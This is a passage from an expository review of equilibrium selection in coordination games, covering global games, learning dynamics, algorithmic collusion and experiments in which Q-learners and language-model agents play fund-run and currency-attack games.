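In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz raise a more general objection. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others, who are themselves choosing best responses to some beliefs, and so on. They prove that if every action is the best one in some possible state, then for any rationalizable action, some small change in the agent's beliefs makes that action the only rationalizable one. Global games use one particular change in beliefs, and other changes can select different actions.

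A version of their example fits the joining problem. Two agents can each join a platform at a cost that is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4, and only the first agent learns which. If the cost is 0.6, each gains 0.4 if both join, and an agent that joins alone loses 0.6. In that case, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message. The second agent's computer confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a one-half probability of being lost.

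If the second agent receives nothing, it puts a probability of 2/3 on a cost of 1.4 and stays out. If the first agent sends a message and gets no reply, it puts a probability of 2/3 on its message having been lost. It therefore expects the second agent to stay out, so it stays out too. The argument repeats at every step, so neither agent joins, no matter how many messages get through.

If the cost of 1.4 is replaced with −0.2, the second agent, on receiving nothing, thinks the first has probably joined, so it joins too, and by the same chain of reasoning both agents always join. Yet after 20 messages, an agent in either story knows that the cost is 0.6, knows that the other knows it, and so on for 20 levels. An observer who could check only those levels couldn't tell the stories apart. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions robust to such changes are those that hold for every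 rationalizable action. In the joining example at a cost of 0.6, joining and not joining are both rationalizable, so no robust prediction can rule out either.

Good replies to this objection narrow it more than they refute it. In the second story, the agents initially thought a cost of −0.2 was as likely as one of 0.6. Weinstein and Yildiz note that Kajii and Morris (1997) instead require the true payoffs to have been very likely from the start. Under that requirement, nearby models can select staying out, the risk-dominant outcome here, but not joining. This seems the better standard when agents have seen many platforms and know how costs vary, but they lack that shared starting point when a rule has no precedent.

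Angeletos and Pavan suggest that an observer can treat uncertainty about beliefs the same way as uncertainty about the selection rule. Probabilistic predictions that hold under every selection would then still be useful.

Third, a forecaster may have good reason to doubt only some of the agents' common knowledge. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) studies which predictions remain robust in that case. In one application, two players are each unsure whether the other can see their action before responding. A robust prediction is then that each player chooses either its "leader action", the one it would choose if the other could see it and respond, or the best response to the other's leader action. For the two agents facing a cost of 0.6, both of these are "join", because an agent that joined visibly could expect the other to follow. The global-games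 forecast, which assumes doubt about the cost instead, is the opposite. The forecaster therefore needs to know what the agents are uncertain about.

### Agents built on the same model

Global games assume that each agent makes its own errors, but agents that run on one language model may make the same ones. What follows is a derivation from the joining example, not a finding about real agents. Let agent i's signal of the cost be

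xᵢ = c + s + eᵢ,

where s is an error that all the agents share and eᵢ is the agent's own error. Agents can't observe s separately, and before seeing their signals they consider every cost equally likely.

The shared error moves every signal by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the signals rank. An agent at the cut-off still considers every rank equally likely and expects half of the others to join. Its best estimate of the cost is still x, so its expected payoff from joining is 1/2 − x. The cut-off therefore remains 0.5 however large the shared error typically is. So a shared error doesn't necessarily restore multiple equilibria as long as agents also have their own errors, even tiny ones.

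The shared error s makes the outcome less predictable. When each agent's own error is very small, the platform fills if the fee c plus s is below 0.5. If s has a standard deviation of 0.1, cutting the fee from 0.7 to 0.4 raises the chance of a full platform from 2 per cent to 84 per cent. Without s, the same cut would raise it from 0 to 100 per cent.

Adding a public signal of the cost with noise τ changes little. For the equilibrium to be unique, the standard deviation of each agent's own error must then be at most τ²√(2π(1 + v)), where v is between 0 and 1 and rises with the size of the shared error. With τ = 0.2, the limit is between 0.10 and 0.14, and a larger shared error raises it slightly.

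The forecast breaks down if agents have no errors of their own and know it. Each agent then knows that every other agent has exactly the same signal, so both outcomes are equilibria at any signal between 0 and 1, just as when everyone knows the cost. If agents had identical signals but wrongly believed that their errors differed, they would still use the cut-off of 0.5.

Real populations may fall between these cases. Suppose a share q of the agents are copies that know they all receive the same signal, while the rest have independent errors, and all errors are very small. Let P be the probability that an independent agent at its cut-off assigns to the copies joining. That agent is indifferent if the cost is qP + (1 − q)/2. At the copies' cut-off, they expect a share 1 − P of the independent agents to join. In equilibrium, the copies can all join if the cost is at most q + (1 − q)(1 − P),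 and can all stay out if it is at least (1 − q)(1 − P). These conditions allow any threshold between (1 − q²)/2 and (1 + q²)/2.

| Share of copies | Possible thresholds | Platform at a cost of 0.7 | Platform at a cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 to 0.52 | empty | full |
| 50% | 0.375 to 0.625 | empty | full or empty |
| 80% | 0.18 to 0.82 | full or empty | full or empty |
| 100% | 0 to 1 | full or empty | full or empty |

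In this model, the fee cut fills the platform, as forecast, provided that copies make up less than about 45 per cent of the agents. Agents on the same model could still make errors of their own if they see different data or work from different instructions. Random sampling of their outputs would help only if it changed their estimates of the cost, not just their final choices. Experiments are needed to show how similar such estimates are in practice.

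Someone may also create a shared error on purpose. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a regime and an opposition leader who can each spend money to shift every citizen's signal by the same amount. Citizens take their signals at face value. A regime on the brink of collapse spends nothing on propaganda, but its opponent spends on counter-propaganda. The opponent spends more when citizens' own errors are smaller. If AI agents all read the same feed, whoever controls it could therefore have more reason to distort it when the agents process it more precisely.

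### Common data and speed in financial runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, apply global games to AI. Investors decide whether to stay in a market or run. Staying costs c, and it returns b only if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors running is at least the system's strength θ. If investors have only private signals about θ, a crisis occurs when θ is below the threshold c/b. The paper considers three ways AI investors might differ from human ones.

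First, AI investors may have more precise signals. This doesn't move the threshold, but it makes behaviour more abrupt, so that almost everyone stays invested above the threshold and almost everyone runs below it.

Second, they may rely on the same data and similar models. Danielsson and Uthemann model this as public information becoming more precise relative to private information, which can bring back multiple equilibria. This is reasonable for a data feed that all investors know they share. It is less suitable for a common error hidden inside each investor's own estimate, which, by the derivation above, need not bring back multiple equilibria. The relative precision of the two signals also doesn't determine the number of equilibria by itself. In the normal model, private noise of 0.1 with public noise of 0.2 gives one equilibrium, while 0.01 with 0.02, the same ratio, allows several.

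Third, AI investors may be faster. A human who tries to run succeeds only with probability p, while an AI investor always succeeds. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold becomes

θ\* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

For example, with c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all investors are human, 0.40 when half are AI and 0.50 when all are. If every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of a crisis rises from 30 to 50 per cent. This effect doesn't require multiple equilibria or any change in what investors know. The paper doesn't estimate p or μ for real markets, so the formula can be used to forecast the direction of the effect but not its size.

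Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks set up emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a given amount. If AI investors know about it, they have no reason to coordinate on a run that pays off only if prices fall further. Given the signalling results, it also helps that the central bank commits to the rule in advance, because its activation then reveals nothing about what the bank has privately learned since.

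## Which equilibrium do learning agents settle on, and how fast do they leave it?

Global games select an equilibrium through what agents infer from their signals. Learning theories instead model how agents adjust from their current behavior, so the same fee cut can affect two otherwise identical platforms differently if their histories differ. Researchers usually compare the results of both approaches with payoff dominance and risk dominance, two criteria that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out in 1988 and that depend only on the game's payoffs.

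*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a game in which the criteria conflict. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses A or B.

| | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff from B | 3 | 2 |

Both pairs of matching choices are equilibria, and "both A" is payoff-dominant. The argument for expecting "both A" is that every agent prefers it and knows that the others do too. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff-dominant equilibria priority for roughly this reason.

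The argument for risk dominance is that each agent may be unsure what the other will choose. If the other agent is equally likely to choose A or B, choosing A yields 2 on average and choosing B yields 2.5, so "both B" is risk-dominant. A is the better choice only if the other agent chooses it with probability above 2/3. Talking beforehand may not remove this uncertainty, because even an agent that intends to choose B earns more if the other chooses A, and so has a reason to promise A. This makes promises less credible here than in the joining example.

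### Where the agents start

Neither criterion depends on what the agents are doing now. If each agent instead chooses its best response to the share that joined in the last period, the tipping point separates the shares that lead to "all join" from those that lead to "none join". These two ranges are the equilibria's basins of attraction.

Cutting the cost from 0.7 to 0.4 doubles the range of starting shares that lead to everyone joining, from 30 to 60 per cent of the possible shares. If new platforms open with a share drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, twice as many of them will fill. But a platform that starts empty stays empty under best response, whereas global games predict that it will fill.

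The two theories also disagree about what happens when the operator reverses a policy. The table follows one platform through a series of costs.

| Net cost | Best response, starting from the previous outcome | Global game with very little noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | empty | empty |
| 0.4 | empty | full |
| −0.1 | full | full |
| 0.4 | full | full |
| 0.7 | full | empty |
| 1.1 | empty | empty |

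Under best response, the platform is empty the first time it charges 0.4 and full the second time. This happens because the platform fills only when the cost falls below 0 and empties only when it rises above 1. Between 0 and 1, the current cost doesn't determine whether the platform is full or empty, an effect called hysteresis.

A temporary discount can therefore have a permanent effect if it lasts long enough. Suppose a tenth of the agents, chosen at random, reconsider each week, and the operator lowers the cost of joining from 0.7 to −0.1. After 11 weeks, 69 per cent have joined. If the discount ends then, the platform empties again, because the tipping point is 70 per cent. After 12 weeks, 72 per cent have joined, and the platform continues to fill even when the cost returns to 0.7. An operator that tried the discount for only 11 weeks could easily conclude that it attracts members only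 temporarily.

### Counting the mistakes

Best response never moves a group out of an equilibrium, but real agents sometimes experiment or make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) add a small probability of mistakes to best-response processes. Enough simultaneous mistakes can carry a group from any outcome to any other, so its starting point eventually stops mattering. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which is called stochastically stable.

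The stochastically stable equilibrium can be found by counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Suppose ten agents each join a platform when at least 40 per cent joined in the last period. Four must join by mistake at the same time to tip an empty platform, while seven must leave by mistake to tip a full one. If each agent errs with a small probability ε, the chance of tipping an empty platform is roughly proportional to ε⁴, and the chance of tipping a full one to ε⁷. As ε goes to zero, tipping a full platform becomes far rarer than tipping an empty one, so "all join" is stochastically stable. At a cost of 0.7, the threshold is 70 per cent, so the counts are reversed and "none join" is stochastically stable.

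In a two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, so agents must make more mistakes to leave it. Stochastic stability and global games therefore both predict that the fee cut will fill the platform.

An empty platform fills when at least four of the ten agents err in the same period. If each errs 5 per cent of the time, the chance of this is about 0.001 per period, so the platform fills after about a thousand periods on average. It then stays full for about 12 million periods. With 50 agents, 20 must err together to fill it, and the expected wait rises to about 10¹³ periods.

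| Chance of a mistake | Periods to fill, 10 agents | Periods to fill, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10¹³ |
| 10% | 80 | 4 × 10⁷ |

If agents reconsider once an hour, a thousand periods is six weeks and 10¹³ periods is about a billion years. Software can reconsider much faster, but even at once a second the larger platform would take about 300,000 years. In a deployment that lasts months, the behavior of 50 such agents therefore depends nearly entirely on where they start, and the long-run forecast is not useful for predicting it. Making mistakes rarer sharpens the long-run forecast but also lengthens the wait before it applies.

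### Small neighbourhoods

The wait is so long because every agent responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993) pointed out in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that it can be much shorter if agents interact with only a few others.

If the 50 agents are arranged in a circle and the value of joining is the share of an agent's two neighbours that joined, an agent facing a cost of 0.4 will join once one neighbour has, because joining is then worth 0.5. If two adjacent agents join by mistake in the same period, each gives the other a reason to stay, and the agents on either side join next. Joining then spreads by one agent in each direction every period. If agents make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, some adjacent pair joins by mistake about once every nine periods, so the platform is almost full within a few dozen periods instead of 10¹³.

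The wait no longer grows with the population, because a larger circle contains more places where the spread can begin. Hysteresis also largely disappears. If the cost goes back to 0.7, an agent with only one joining neighbour does better to leave, so when two adjacent agents leave by mistake, leaving spreads from them around the circle. The outcome soon depends on whether the cost is above or below one half, as in a global game.

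Local contact speeds up convergence to equilibrium only in some networks. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, find slow convergence in well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast convergence in poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid. Agents will therefore probably converge more slowly in a marketplace where any agent can hire any other than in small, stable teams.

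### What kind of mistakes?

The number of mistakes needed to upset each equilibrium determines where the population settles only if all mistakes are about equally likely. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates this with an example in which everyone gets a payoff of 8 in one equilibrium and 6 in another. The better equilibrium survives only while at least 60 per cent of agents play it, so mistakes by about 40 per cent upset it, whereas upsetting the other takes mistakes by about 60 per cent. With equal mistake rates, the population therefore ends up in the equilibrium with a payoff of 6.

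But agents that already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. If they err at a rate of εᵃ instead of ε, then in a population of 100 the probability of upsetting the better equilibrium is roughly ε⁴⁰ᵃ, compared with ε⁶⁰ for the worse one. Once a exceeds 1.5, the better equilibrium is harder to upset and the prediction reverses. If agents err 5 per cent of the time in the worse equilibrium, this requires an error rate below about 1.1 per cent in the better one, which is plausible.

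Bergin and Lipman prove that suitable mistake rates can support any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, including every strict equilibrium (one in which each agent would lose by changing its action). Their result requires the rates to go to zero at different speeds. Halving the mistake rate in one equilibrium would not change which outcome is selected in the limit. But at the rates real agents have, a constant factor can matter a great deal. With ten agents and a cost of 0.7, "none join" is stochastically stable under equal rates. If agents instead err 5 per cent of the time when the platform is empty and 0.4 per cent when it is full, the platform will be full more than half the time.

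This is damaging for any forecast that treats mistakes as an unexplained background rate. It matters less when the forecaster can measure the mistakes, as with a simple learning program, where the exploration rate is often a setting in the code.

Mistakes that depend on payoffs can also shorten the wait. Young and Kreindler, in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that convergence can be rapid even when a large population is fully mixed. The joining example illustrates one way for this to happen. Suppose an agent joins with probability

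1 / (1 + e^(−(n − c)/σ)),

where σ measures how random its choices are. Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones. With σ at 0.15 and a cost of 0.4, an agent joins an empty platform, and loses 0.4, about 6.5 per cent of the time. Those first members make joining less costly, so more agents join by mistake in the next period, and so on. A very large platform passes the tipping point after about 21 periods and settles at 98 per cent. With a constant mistake rate of 5 per cent it would, for practical purposes, never fill.

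The same randomness narrows the range of costs where the outcome depends on history. Two stable outcomes coexist only when the cost is between about 0.41 and 0.59, instead of between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knows σ can therefore be fairly confident about the effect of a cut from 0.7 to 0.4, but not about the effect of a cut from 0.7 to 0.5.

Weidenholzer (2010), in the survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, points out another weakness of models in which everyone interacts with everyone: adding an action that no agent would deliberately choose can change which equilibrium is selected. For example, suppose the ten agents have a third option, in which an agent loses 1 but every agent that joins gets a bonus of 1. At a cost of 0.7, a single agent that picks this option by mistake makes joining worthwhile for the other nine. Filling the platform now takes one mistake, while emptying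 it still takes four, so "all join" becomes stochastically stable. Weidenholzer reports that if the population is large enough, selection under local interaction is more robust to such added actions and to the way mistakes arise.

Agents may also copy successful actions instead of working out best responses. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose everyone starts at B and earns 2. If two agents try A by mistake and meet, they earn 4 each, and agents that copy the most profitable action will all switch to A. In a large population, it would take many more mistakes to make B look better again. Weidenholzer's survey includes several models in which imitation leads to the payoff-dominant outcome, because imitators don't weigh the risk of choosing A alone.

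### When the algorithm's design makes the selection

Since the outcome depends on how agents explore, whoever designs the exploration rule has some control over which equilibrium they reach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, make this precise for a particular kind of learner. It plays a fixed strategy for a long stretch, then tests whether its beliefs about the other players fit what it observed. If they fail the test, it draws new beliefs at random. If they pass, it usually keeps them, but it sometimes draws new ones anyway, with probability

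ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a small number, V is the total discounted payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Players that are doing well rarely explore.

Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, the learners spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(V) among the players. One dissatisfied player is enough to disrupt an equilibrium, because its new behaviour contradicts the others' beliefs and makes them revise those beliefs too.

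For example, suppose one equilibrium gives two players payoffs of 1 and 5, and another gives them 2 each. Let f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01. In the first equilibrium, the worse-off player explores 1 per cent of the time. In the second, each player explores 0.01 per cent of the time, so this equilibrium lasts about 50 times as long. The learners favour the second equilibrium although the first has the higher total payoff.

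A designer can change which equilibrium the learners favour by making one player explore more at a given payoff. If the second player uses f(V) = V/4, it explores as if it were earning a quarter of its payoff. The lowest values are then 1 in the first equilibrium and 0.5 in the second, so the learners favour the first. That player earns 5 there, which is more than it earns in the other equilibrium.

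When all players are identical and use the same f, the rule favours the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff. In the joining example, this is "all join" at any cost between 0 and 1, both before and after the fee cut. So even when learners rarely make mistakes, payoffs alone don't determine the forecast. Equal mistake rates select the risk-dominant outcome, while exploration that falls with satisfaction selects the payoff-dominant one.

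An outcome that benefits the agents may harm everyone else. Wang and Wu apply the result to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. In the earlier example, the price is 15 minus total output and the unit cost is 6. Before any subsidy, the two firms each produce 3 units and earn 9 per period. If each produced only 2.25 units, each would earn about 10.1 and customers would pay more.

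Repeating the competitive outcome forever is one equilibrium. The firms can also sustain the lower output by returning to 3 units for a while whenever one of them cheats. Cheating gains a firm about 1.3 once and costs it about 1.1 in each punishment period, so two punishment periods are enough to deter it if the firms are patient. Both firms earn more in the collusive equilibrium, so the learners explore less there and stay longer.

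Wang and Wu prove that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive if the firms are patient enough, remember enough past periods, observe output accurately enough and have suitable learning settings. This holds even though no firm's program is designed to maximize joint profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible when all firms produce the same amount.

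Longer memory never lowers the profit that the worst-off firm expects in the selected outcome, because firms with a longer memory can ignore the oldest period and play any equilibrium that was available with a shorter one. A regulator could therefore consider limiting pricing agents' memory, although the theorem doesn't quantify the effect of a given limit.

This collusion is "inevitable", as Wang and Wu call it, only under demanding conditions. The learners need to know how payoffs arise, start and end their test periods together, and restart the game to collect data. Competing firms would have little reason to synchronize their programs like this unless they were already cooperating. The result also describes the limit of very rare exploration, so the waiting-time problem applies to it too. It is better evidence of how an exploration rule can select collusion than of how often pricing programs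 collude.

Designers can also remove the multiplicity. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that teams of language-model agents are often unstable because nothing determines which of several ways of working together they will adopt. One agent may split up a problem while another expects a debate. They propose rewarding each agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. If this reward is strong enough relative to the agents' influence on each other, only one equilibrium remains.

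In the joining example, the formula with σ has the same effect when σ is above 0.25. With σ at 0.3, the fee cut raises the share that joins from 13 to 78 per cent wherever the platform starts. The drawback is that 22 per cent of agents stay out of a platform that would give them a gain of 0.38. Xie and colleagues report average improvements on reasoning and planning tasks of 4.3 percentage points when they steer fixed models through prompts, and 8.5 points when they also train the models. They treat the uniqueness condition mainly as a guide to design, because it can be too strict for large language models.

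### Changing how some agents treat risk

A designer who controls only some of the agents faces a harder problem. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, Mohammadi and colleagues consider a planner who wants to move a population from B to A by making some agents more willing to take risks. An agent with risk parameter β values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) log E[e^(βZ)],

which approaches the ordinary average as β goes to zero. With β = 2, a 5 per cent chance of 4 and a 95 per cent chance of nothing is worth about 2.5 to the agent, although the average is 0.2. A risk-neutral agent chooses A only if more than two thirds of the population does. An agent with β = 2 needs only about 2 per cent.

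All agents start risk-neutral, and the planner raises β to 2 for a share p of them. In a large population with rare mistakes, the long-run outcome depends on p as follows.

| Share of agents changed | Long-run outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.1% | everyone chooses B | 2 |
| 4.1% to 33.3% | changed agents choose A, the rest choose B | 1.92 to just under 2 |
| Above 33.3% | everyone chooses A | 4 |

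A planner who gradually extends the programme will therefore first split the population and lower its average payoff. The average falls by at most about 4 per cent, but the loss falls entirely on the changed agents. When the planner has changed 20 per cent of the agents, those agents earn 0.8 on average, down from 2, while the others earn 2.2 because they occasionally meet an agent that has chosen A. If different firms own the agents, the first firms to take part would lose while the rest gained.

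The split lasts because it takes more mistakes to leave than to reach. With 20 changed agents out of 100, going from "all B" to the split takes three mistakes, while going back takes 18. Going from the split to "all A" takes 47, and the reverse takes 34. Young's method adds up the fewest mistakes needed to reach each outcome from the other two. The total is 37 for the split, 50 for "all A" and 52 for "all B", so the split is stochastically stable.

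Making agents more willing to take risks helps only if the planner changes enough of them and the changed agents will choose A before half the population does. Adding new risk-seeking agents is less efficient than changing existing ones. In a population of 100, the planner needs to change 34 agents or add 51.

Mohammadi and colleagues don't estimate how long these transitions take, and the figure of 34 seems to be of little practical use. With 34 changed agents, reaching "all A" from the split takes 33 mistakes and returning takes 34, so "all A" is stochastically stable by a margin of one mistake. If agents revised one at a time and made mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the population would stay split for more than 10²⁴ revisions on average. A planner who can't wait for mistakes must change enough agents to make A the best response for everyone else, which takes 67 out of 100.

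## Do AI agents settle where the theories predict?

Payoff dominance, risk dominance, global games and learning can each predict a different outcome for the same payoffs. The most direct way to compare these theories is to fix the payoffs, let AI agents play and see where they settle. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, did this with a game about runs on an investment fund. Some of the agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The others were language models, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it in text before choosing.

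### A fund that can suffer a run

Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them choose at the same moment whether to redeem their share or stay, and the other 20 always stay. An investor that redeems gets 1. To raise that money the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption leaves less for those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one that stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

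where θ, the "fundamental", measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1.

If θ is below 0.5, an investor does best to redeem even when nobody else does. If θ is above a limit that Anand and colleagues put at 0.77, an investor does best to stay whatever the others do. Between 0.5 and 0.77, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria, and every investor earns more when all stay.

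The selection theories divide this range at different points. Under payoff dominance, everyone stays once θ exceeds 0.5. Under risk dominance, investors redeem below about 0.558, the point at which an investor is indifferent if it expects each of the others to redeem independently with probability 1/2. The paper's formula for the global-games threshold, which treats every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 as equally likely, gives about 0.572. This threshold is slightly higher because heavy redemptions hurt those who stay more than light ones help them. The experiment used values of θ about 0.025 apart, so it can hardly distinguish 0.558 from 0.572, but it can distinguish either from 0.5 or 0.77.

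| What investors know | Theory | Q-learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ exactly | Either outcome from 0.5 to 0.77 | All switch at about 0.56 | Some redeem and some stay |
| θ exactly, and the fund may default | No change | Switch at about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| A private signal within 0.01 of θ | Switch at about 0.57 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| A private signal within 0.05 of θ | Gradual switch around 0.57 | Redeem more than predicted | Close to theory |

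Anand and colleagues also ran the game with a single active investor, who has nobody to coordinate with. Both kinds of agent switched at about 0.5 in that version, as they should. The departures from theory in the table therefore come from interaction or from default risk, not from a failure to handle the basic choice.

### Where Q-learners settle

Each Q-learner played 500,000 rounds, and Anand and colleagues repeated the training 25 times. The learners chose at random at first and then less and less often, each making about 100,000 random choices in all. They never saw the payoff formula. After each round, a learner took the action it had just chosen and moved its estimate of that action's value a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received.

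When the learners knew θ, they all redeemed if it was below the risk-dominant threshold and all stayed if it was above, in run after run. Anand and colleagues observe that the learners behave as if each expected the others to choose at random. The training schedule may explain this. In the early rounds the others do choose at random, so about half of them redeem, and each learner estimates what staying earns under those conditions. When θ is 0.6, staying earns about 1.07 on average. As random choices become rarer, learners begin to stay, which makes staying even better for the others. When θ is 0.53, staying earns only about 0.95, and the same process leads everyone to redeem.

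On this reading, the learners reach the risk-dominant outcome because training starts them near an even split, which lies in that outcome's basin of attraction. Learners that started with a strong tendency to redeem might settle elsewhere, so the result supports risk dominance as a forecast more for newly trained Q-learners than for experienced ones.

### When rare losses outweigh the average

In another version of the game, θ is the probability that the fund's investments pay off. An investor that stays gets double its remaining share of the assets with probability θ, and nothing if the fund defaults. The average payoff from staying is the same as before for every θ and every number of redemptions, so all the selection theories predict no change for investors that care only about average payoffs.

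The Q-learners instead redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85. Above 0.77, redeeming is not an equilibrium, because staying is the best action even if everyone else redeems. A set forecast that listed every equilibrium would therefore have been wrong. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes the result as a "lose-lose" equilibrium, but this description is incorrect above 0.77.

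The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying is then worth 1.6 on average and redeeming 1. If a learner starts with an accurate estimate of 1.6 for staying and then meets five defaults in a row, its estimate falls to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94. Redeeming now looks better, so the learner stops staying and can correct its estimate only when a random choice makes it stay again. The chance that any given five stays in a row all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, so such a run is almost certain over tens of thousands of stays. Each learner that stops staying also lowers the payoff from staying for the others.

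Variations on the experiment support this explanation. When a defaulting fund still paid back 0.75, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77. At a θ of 0.8, the learners first came to stay, then drifted back to redeeming. They drifted sooner when they gave more weight to recent payoffs, and the slowest learners had not drifted by the end of training. An evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that Q-learners cope well with default risk.

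Milgrom and Roberts's bounds on adaptive learning don't apply to a Q-learner that has misjudged the value of staying, because they cover only learners that eventually respond well to what others have been doing. Before applying equilibrium bounds to such programs, a forecaster should check whether the programs' estimates of each action's payoff are accurate.

### Why identical language models disagree

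Anand and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, for all 30 language-model investors. They sent a separate request for each investor, with the same description of the game, including the payoff formula. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The investors all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77. In between, some redeemed and some stayed.

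The model's written reasoning suggests why. At a θ of 0.55, the copies that stayed assumed the others would choose the outcome best for everyone. Those that redeemed assumed that everyone would play safe, assumed that the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or considered only the worst case. The copies calculated the break-even point fairly accurately. In the version with default risk, staying and redeeming are equally good at a θ of 0.55 if 13.3 others redeem, and the copies' average answer was 13.6. At 0.6, both figures were 20. Default risk barely affected the copies because they compared average payoffs and had no history of painful losses.

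Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects the theory itself, which doesn't determine what to expect of others in this range. Even at temperature zero, tiny numerical errors that vary between requests can change which line of reasoning the model follows when several are equally defensible.

The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on choices. A second language model extracted the beliefs from the reasoning texts, and its instructions included each investor's final decision. Another prompt supplied a list of standard categories for sorting the beliefs. The method may therefore account for some of the close match between beliefs and actions.

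Partial redemption does not fit a forecast that either all investors redeem or none do. A mixed equilibrium does not easily explain it either. For an investor to be indifferent between redeeming and not redeeming, as a mixed equilibrium requires, roughly 13 of the 29 other investors would have to redeem at a θ of 0.55, 20 at 0.6 and 24 at 0.65. Redemptions would therefore have to rise as the fund got stronger, but the language models redeemed less. Only the interval from 0 to 100 per cent contains the result, and that interval is uninformative.

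Anand and colleagues also tried removing the financial story from the prompt and calling the choices "Action A" and "Action B". Fewer copies then chose the equivalent of redeeming. They conjecture that mentioning money makes the model more cautious because of its training. A version that told the story in everyday language, without equations, gave much the same results as the original prompt.

### What private signals change

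With private signals, the language models came close to the global-games forecast. Each investor's prompt now specified that θ was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the investor's signal contained an independent error of up to a stated size. At a θ of 0.55 with errors of up to 0.05, every copy assumed that the others would follow a cut-off rule, redeeming if their signals were low enough. The copies still acted differently from one another, but now because their signals differed.

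In that run, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed. If all of them had used the theoretical cut-off of 0.572, about 22 would have redeemed on average, and 16 or fewer would have done so only about 2 per cent of the time. This suggests that some copies used a lower cut-off, although it is a single run and the averages over several runs follow the theory closely.

Giving agents less accurate information made them easier to predict, which is surprising but agrees with the theory. However, the model may have been reciting a known solution. Textbooks introduce global games with a uniform prior and independent errors, and in some of the reasoning texts the model explicitly identified the game as a global game. Anand and colleagues take the disagreement in the game without signals as evidence that the model wasn't reciting a known solution. That argument doesn't apply to the game with signals, where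 the copies agreed on the published answer.

Q-learners, which can't recognize a textbook problem, followed the theory when signal errors were at most 0.01 but redeemed too often when errors could reach 0.05. Learners with different signals often make different choices near the threshold, and those that redeem reduce what the others earn by staying. These lower earnings reduce the learners' estimates of the value of staying, much as defaults do. But they led to stable partial redemption, while defaults led to a drift towards everyone redeeming.

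### How signal accuracy moves the threshold

*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) varied the accuracy of signals more widely in a game with two Q-learners. Each decides whether to attack a currency at a cost of 18. A successful attack pays θ, which here measures the pressure on the currency, so a higher θ favours attacking. When θ is between 0 and 100, an attack succeeds only if both learners join it. At 100 or above, one attacker is enough. In the games with signals, θ changes every round, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50.

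Yang first held θ fixed, so the learners could discover its value through experience. They mostly attacked when θ was above 36 and held back when it was below. This is again the risk-dominant threshold, because an attacker that assigns a 50% chance to its partner joining expects to earn θ/2 − 18.

Yang then gave each learner a private signal of θ and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The table shows the average signal above which one of the two learners attacked, at three learning rates (the weight a learner gives its latest payoff). The theoretical values are for signals sorted into 90 bands, as the learners received them. The last column shows results that Yang reports from an experiment with people by Szkup and Trevino (2020).

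| Standard deviation of signal error | Theory | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 41.8 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 37.2 | 63.2 | 35.8 |

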